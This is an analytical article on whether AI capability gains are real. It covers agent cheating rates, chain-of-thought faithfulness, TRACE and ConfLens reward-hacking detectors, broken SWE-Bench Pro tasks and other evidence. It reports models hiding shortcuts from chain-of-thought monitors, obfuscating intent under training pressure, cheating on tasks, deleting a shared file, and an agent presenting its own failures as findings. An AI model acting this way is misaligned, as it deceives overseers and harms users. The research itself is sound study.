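The newest comparison, from December 2026, also points to differences between developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%, the Gemini 4 models at 8.0% to 19.5%, and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

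Small differences in these rates mean little, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate doesn't measure how inflated its benchmark scores are, because Gray Swan uses its own scenarios and some of what it counts as cheating has nothing to do with a test score. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

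The rates for the latest OpenAI models are much lower than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR and Gray Swan used different tasks. Better training could explain the drop. But METR warned in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that if later models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to avoid detection.

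## Finding shortcuts in a model's reasoning

When an agent edits a test or downloads a published fix, the record of its actions shows it. But a model that copies a leaked answer into a mathematics solution may leave no sign of this outside its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought reveals the shortcut only if the text is faithful, meaning that it states what determined the answer. A model can instead write a convincing derivation for an answer it got some other way.

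### Planted hints

Researchers test faithfulness by giving a model a shortcut. They ask it the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of changes to the hinted answer in which the chain of thought does so.

The hint usually points to a wrong answer. If the model answered correctly without the hint, a switch to the hinted answer is easier to attribute to the hint (*CRoS*, 2026). *CRoS* also used open-ended questions, because a model can land on a hinted multiple-choice option by chance.

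Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of planted hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anyone relying on these acknowledgements would have missed three quarters of Claude's hint-driven answers. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

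Young ran a similar test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict it well. The table gives results for the five hints that add text to the prompt, under two ways of judging the chain of thought.

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude judge) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
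|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The Claude judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method accepted any matching keyword, such as "professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The large gap for the professor hint suggests that the models' reasoning usually mentioned the professor but often didn't give the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. For someone looking for shortcuts, a mention may be enough to prompt a closer check.

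Some of the changed answers may be unrelated to the hint. When Young only moved the target option to first place, 186 answers changed to it. If chance also accounts for 186 of the 650 cases in the table's first row, the models had no influence to acknowledge in those 186, and their faithfulness on the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint, and possible updates to the model. Faithfulness rates therefore depend heavily on the test, so comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures can't show whether models have become more open.

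Models may also respond differently to wrong hints than to leaked benchmark answers, which are usually right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

How a cue reaches a model also affects how openly the model acknowledges using it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about a user's preferences in scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Every model was less likely to say it was tailoring its answer when the cue came from a tool than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less open about tailoring when they had to infer the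 preference from raw material such as emails.

Agents often find leaked solutions through tools, so their chains of thought may be less revealing than the usual hint tests suggest. But Gema and colleagues studied matters of opinion, and an answer that agrees with the user's preference doesn't prove that the cue caused it.

A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These low rates cover only one kind of contradiction, so they don't conflict with the much worse results on hints. The paper also describes models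 using subtly illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look proven.

Shortcuts are harder to count when a model's written reasoning is unfaithful. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 correct answers depend on a leak, and its written reasoning mentions the leak in a quarter of those 20. A reader who counts the mentions finds five. The reader could multiply by four to get the right number, but only if they knew how often that model mentions that particular leak when it uses it.

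### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a method that does not depend on what the model admits. It is called TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, and it assumes that a shortcut takes less work than solving the problem. A model that already has the answer from a leak should be able to give it long before its written derivation is finished. The method works as follows:

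1. Record the model's full chain of thought.
2. Cut the text off at successive points.
3. At each point, insert a marker that ends the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues sample five answers.
4. Calculate the share of these answers that the verifier rewards.
5. Plot that share against the percentage of the reasoning kept. The area under the curve (AUC) is the TRACE score.
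6. Flag the response if its score is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

In an invented example, the problem is to count the committees of three people that can be formed from five women and four men, with at least one woman and one man on each committee. The answer is 70, and whoever built the dataset carelessly labeled the problem "Problem 70". Two models write the same derivation, but one takes its answer from the label.

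| Reasoning kept | Last step written | Honest model: rewarded answers | Hint-driven model: rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 25% | There are 84 possible committees | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 50% | 10 of them have only women | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 75% | 4 of them have only men | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 100% | 84 − 10 − 4 = 70 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.375 for the honest model and 0.975 for the one that relies on the hint. If the average area before training was 0.45, TRACE flags only the hint-driven response. A monitor that reads the text can't tell the two responses apart because they are worded identically.

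To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version of the mathematics training, the correct answer appeared as a hint, in the form of the problem's number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. A response counted as a hack if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. For the hints, the researchers checked this by substituting a wrong hint.

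In one problem, numbered 0, a chess knight gains two carrots each time it lands on a black square and loses one on every move. It must return to its starting square, and the task is to find the most carrots it can earn. The answer is 0 because a knight alternates between colors, so it gains two carrots and loses two over every two moves. The trained model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then gave 0 as the maximum.

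Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, language models that read the chain of thought and look for hacking. They measured both with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of flagged responses that are hacks and R is the share of hacks that the method flags. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on hints, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

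A detector can get a fairly high F1 score even if it can't tell hacks from other responses. If half of the responses are hacks, flagging every response gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The monitor's F1 of 0.7 in mathematics may therefore be little better than flagging everything, and TRACE's 0.6 in programming is not strong evidence that it works well there.

Monitors did better when using the shortcut required some written work. For example, when the researchers disguised a hint of 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, the model tended to write out the calculation, which a large monitor could catch.

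TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. The researchers divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model found that answers were hidden in the problem numbers, but it could not do so when the responses were grouped by a monitor's verdicts instead. This method could help repair a benchmark, although the planted loophole was simpler than many real leaks.

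### Measuring early confidence

TRACE needs a verifier and many sampled answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, proposed a cheaper method in September 2026 that measures how soon a model settles on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. After each step of the reasoning, the method, called ConfLens, makes the model begin its final answer and records the probability pᵢ of each possible next token. Its confidence score is

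C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If four tokens are equally likely, C is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, C is −0.17. A value closer to zero means the model is more committed to one answer. As in TRACE, the area under the curve summarizes how early the model commits.

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of shortcut:

- **Explicit hint:** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a given value, which is correct. The model gets no special training.
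- **Implicit hint:** The model goes through RLVR on prompts that contain the correct answer without identifying it as such, for instance as a question number.
- **Biased reward:** The prompts are normal, but the verifier also accepts wrong answers with a certain feature. In mathematics, it accepts any number divisible by 5, and in programming, any answer that contains a 2.

One model trained with the biased reward had to find the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. It correctly found the two parts, 1 and 15, which add up to 16, but it answered 15.

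The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The monitor is GPT-4o.

| Task and shortcut | Monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, biased reward | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Programming, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Programming, implicit hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
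| Programming, biased reward | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

Both early-answer methods worked well in mathematics when the model had learned the shortcut during training. Neither did much better than the monitor on explicit hints in programming. The main advantage of ConfLens is speed. It took 0.35 seconds per mathematics question, compared with 3.82 for TRACE.

The comparison is probably unfair to monitors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues' published prompt includes the response but not the question, so the model may not have been given the hint. The early-answer methods also had the advantage of cutoffs set using labeled examples, which evaluators often lack because none exist for a shortcut that nobody has discovered yet.

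Training on hints can also damage a model's performance when no hint is given. In one problem, 93 students each take mathematics, a language or both, with 70 in mathematics and 54 in a language. The trained model correctly worked out that 39 take only mathematics. With no hint to copy, it then changed its answer to 28, saying this fitted "typical problem constraints and options".

### Training that teaches models to hide shortcuts

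A developer who can detect hacking in the chain of thought might want to penalize it during training. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this approach in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). As Wang and colleagues describe the study, a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning detected exploits better than monitors given only the outcome. But when the monitor's output became part of the reward, the agent learned under strong training pressure to keep hacking and hide its intent.

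After such training, reasoning that shows no shortcuts is weaker evidence that the model took none. If a monitor flags 20% of a model's answers before the training and 2% afterwards, the model may be taking fewer shortcuts or just writing about them less. Wang and colleagues expect that models penalized for high TRACE scores would similarly learn to delay the shortcut until the end, but they did not test this. Asking models whether they cheated does not solve the problem, because models in AISI's security tests did not reliably admit to it.

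How well a model can hide a shortcut depends partly on how much it can control its reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little of this control. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

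### Early answers without a shortcut

A model may answer early because the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer before they had finished reasoning, without planting any hints. On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the answers were already quite accurate at the start of the reasoning. On the harder science questions of GPQA, accuracy began much lower and rose gradually. An early correct answer may therefore come from a remembered textbook fact rather than a leaked answer.

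This problem grows as models improve. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family generally settled on their final answers earlier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. For a model like this, an immediate correct answer to a competition problem is weak evidence of a leak.

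Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that giving Claude Opus 4.5 meaningless filler text before it answered raised its accuracy on one task from 45.8% to 57.0%. A correct answer with little or no written working can therefore come from real computation.

The opposite mistake is to trust a derivation because it looks sound. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When altering that activity changed the decision, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new one. The experiment concerned tool use, but a model could justify a guessed or remembered answer in the same way.

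Wang and colleagues' threshold is meant to allow for easy problems by comparing a trained model with the original model. In their experiments, training without hacking left the TRACE score flat or lowered it. But training can make a model write more than it needs to on problems it has already solved, which would raise the score without any hacking. If the original model already used the hints, the threshold would be too high and TRACE would miss some hacks. It could also miss a slow shortcut, such as the numerical search for six primes, because the model doesn't have the answer until late in the search.

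There is little evidence on how well these methods work for leading models. Zhang and colleagues used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues found that hacks by stronger models were harder for monitors to detect. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the tests on the newest systems, because cutting off a chain of thought requires making the model continue from text the tester supplies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, do not allow this.

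Even where the methods work, they can't determine the source of an early answer. To find out whether a suspicious answer came from a leak, a researcher still has to remove or change the suspected hint and run the question again.

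## Errors that lower scores, and evidence that gains are real

A model can solve a problem correctly and still fail the test, for example because the scoring program requires a detail that the instructions left out. Faulty benchmarks are common. As of October 2026, Epoch AI had recently looked at eight benchmarks. It rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

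### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of 731 public tasks that led to this decision. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the code and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In another, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

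| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require an implementation detail that the instructions don't mention | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The instructions omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes | Too high |

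The reviews differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, the results were similar, with a main fault that lowers scores in 24.7% of tasks in the engineers' review and 23.3% in the agent review. Both counts may be too small, because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter did not flag. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was more likely to flag a task where a good solution failed than one where a bad solution passed.

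OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that passed every sound task and no others would then score 70%. If A is the score and b is the share of broken tasks, passes on broken tasks must make up at least

A − (1 − b)

of the benchmark. For a score of 80.3%, this is 10.3% of all tasks, or about a third of the broken ones.

Low-coverage tests can explain only some of these passes. The passes make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the agent review's count, and low-coverage tests could account for 4.1 percentage points of that. By the engineers' count, they make up at least 14.4%, and low-coverage tests could account for 9.4 points. That leaves 3.6% to 5% of the benchmark, or roughly 26 to 37 tasks, that the model passed even though their main fault should have made them harder.

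Some of those passes may be legitimate. A test that requires one function name rejects most correct solutions, but an agent that follows the project's naming habits may happen to choose that name. Other passes probably came from published fixes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. As on SWE-bench Verified, a copied or remembered fix meets the hidden requirements, while a model's own correct solution may fail them, so the faulty tests can produce the wrong ranking of models.

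Errors in benchmark tasks can also make progress look smaller. Suppose 24% of tasks reject every honest solution, and the share of tasks a model has the skill to solve rises from 30% to 90%. Its score rises by only about 46 points (0.76 × 60). Repairing the tasks should allow much higher scores. Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the repaired tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* with the network locked, though it may have remembered some of the fixes.

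### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Faulty scoring also played a part in a well-known argument about the limits of reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from the Apple group that had published *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on four puzzles to avoid leaked answers and to raise the difficulty one step at a time.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

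Models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Including a solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

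*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the low scores to the experiment's design. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models got zero for failing to find one. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions also exceeded the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000. Lawsen quotes a model that cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, though the test had few trials.

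The Apple group accepted part of this criticism. Its revised paper leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But accuracy still collapsed on the smaller puzzles. Models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the output limit, as Lawsen's revised reply acknowledges. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early, but that can't explain the typical failure with eight disks, a mistake around move 40 of 255.

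Shojaee and colleagues also ran new tests in response to critics. DeepSeek-R1 still failed the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. Supplying a procedure for solving a checkers puzzle didn't help either, although models have probably seen that puzzle less often than the Tower of Hanoi.

An accumulation of small mistakes explains some of the decline, but not how steep it was. Lawsen notes that a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means 95%, the same error rate per move would let it solve eight disks, which take 255 moves, about 66% of the time (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66). Its actual accuracy was close to zero, so it must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle.

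Writing the program that Lawsen asked for doesn't show that a model can work through the puzzle itself. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so models may remember the code, and knowing a procedure is different from carrying out every step. The best reading is that the reasoning models of early 2025 were bad at executing long procedures without tools, and that the first version of Apple's paper exaggerated this weakness. This does not imply that their scores on ordinary benchmarks were inflated, since most of those problems need far fewer steps.

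Newer models can handle long series of decisions in at least one setting. Mantell and Stewart report that leading models at first had trouble beating Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but half a year later won more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The game changes from run to run, so a memorized list of moves would be useless.

### Open problems and computer-checked proofs

The answer to an open mathematics problem can't have leaked, because nobody knows it yet. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems and wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A lucky guess or an argument that only sounds convincing would fail this check.

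On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that the company's AI, Claude, had helped to find it. The Lean community certified the 17-million-line proof the next day. Three days after the release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of P versus NP. Both proofs have Lean versions, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported that earlier that month, physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof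 about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics.

People contributed to these results in different ways. Alpöge guided the approach in the Riemann hypothesis proof until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence seems to have needed less help during its search. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of a run. People still choose the problems and build such systems. They also have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the original problem, because the checker only determines whether the proof establishes that statement.

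None of the shortcuts that inflate benchmark scores can easily account for these proofs. But they are a model's best results, and so are weak evidence of how often it succeeds. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems. It then has a 95% chance of solving at least one, and its developer will announce the success and not the failures. The proof checker makes this strategy practical because it lets developers discard any number of failed attempts with little effort. Someone who asks a model for a market analysis has no such checker and usually wants the first attempt to be right.

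### Forecasts of events that have not happened

Forecasting contests also have no answers to leak, and they average a model's performance over many questions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

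| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so chance alone would very often produce a gap at least that large. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either the professionals or the bots could really be about 6 points better. But if the 2025 comparison was about as noisy, the improvement of nearly 20 points in a year is more than four times the standard error of the change. The questions change every season, which adds some uncertainty, but the gain is very unlikely to be luck.

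Only the best bots perform this well. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

Bots might do well by copying people's forecasts. Wilson's figures rule out that the bots simply reproduced the professionals' answers, because the two groups' scores would then have been almost identical on every question, and the standard error of the difference would have been close to zero. The bots could still have borrowed from prediction markets or other forecasts on the web, where these existed.

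Copying is a bigger concern in the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together. Metaculus often displays the crowd's combined forecast next to a question, and a combined forecast tends to beat most of the people who contributed to it. A bot that only copied this forecast could rank high but probably wouldn't win, because anyone who improved on the crowd would overtake it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20, 2026. AI systems went on to take the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before.

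De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville also cites a July announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test.

### Newly written mathematics contests

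A new mathematics contest gives models fresh problems that already have agreed answers. RedNote's model earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is strong evidence of real gains because the problems were new that year and the model could not have memorized the solutions.

Comparing an old contest with a new one can also show how leaked answers affect the gap between models. Shojaee and colleagues found that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models did worse, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems. The group also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, letting both use the same total number of tokens across their attempts. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, the oldest of the three tests, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025.

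The reasoning models' lead grew on the newest problems, whereas it should have shrunk if it had come mainly from remembered answers. Harder problems could also have widened the lead, but the human results suggest that the 2025 contest was, if anything, easier. More likely, both kinds of model remembered answers to the older tests, which raised both scores and hid part of the real benefit of reasoning.

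### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most office work lacks the definite answers that mathematics contests and forecasts have. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results against a rubric of what an employee's work would have to achieve. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average.

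This doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected all of those outputs or sent them back for revision, and the items the models met may have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those requiring judgment.

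*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Astra and Fable are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

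Benchmark scores might overstate GPT-6.2 Astra's ability. Mowshowitz describes it as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Epoch graded the work by hand, so that skill would have helped less. But the index could also be an accurate measure of a different ability, solving well-defined problems. The size of the gap between the two models is uncertain too. If there were again 11 tasks, and the difference between the models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the gap's standard error would be about 7.5 points.

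No model met the employee standard on any task, but that result depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level, which is below the employee standard, at analyzing a data center.

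The averages also contain evidence of progress. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's Fable rose from 65% to 82% on hand-graded work between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while OpenAI's Astra stayed at 65%.
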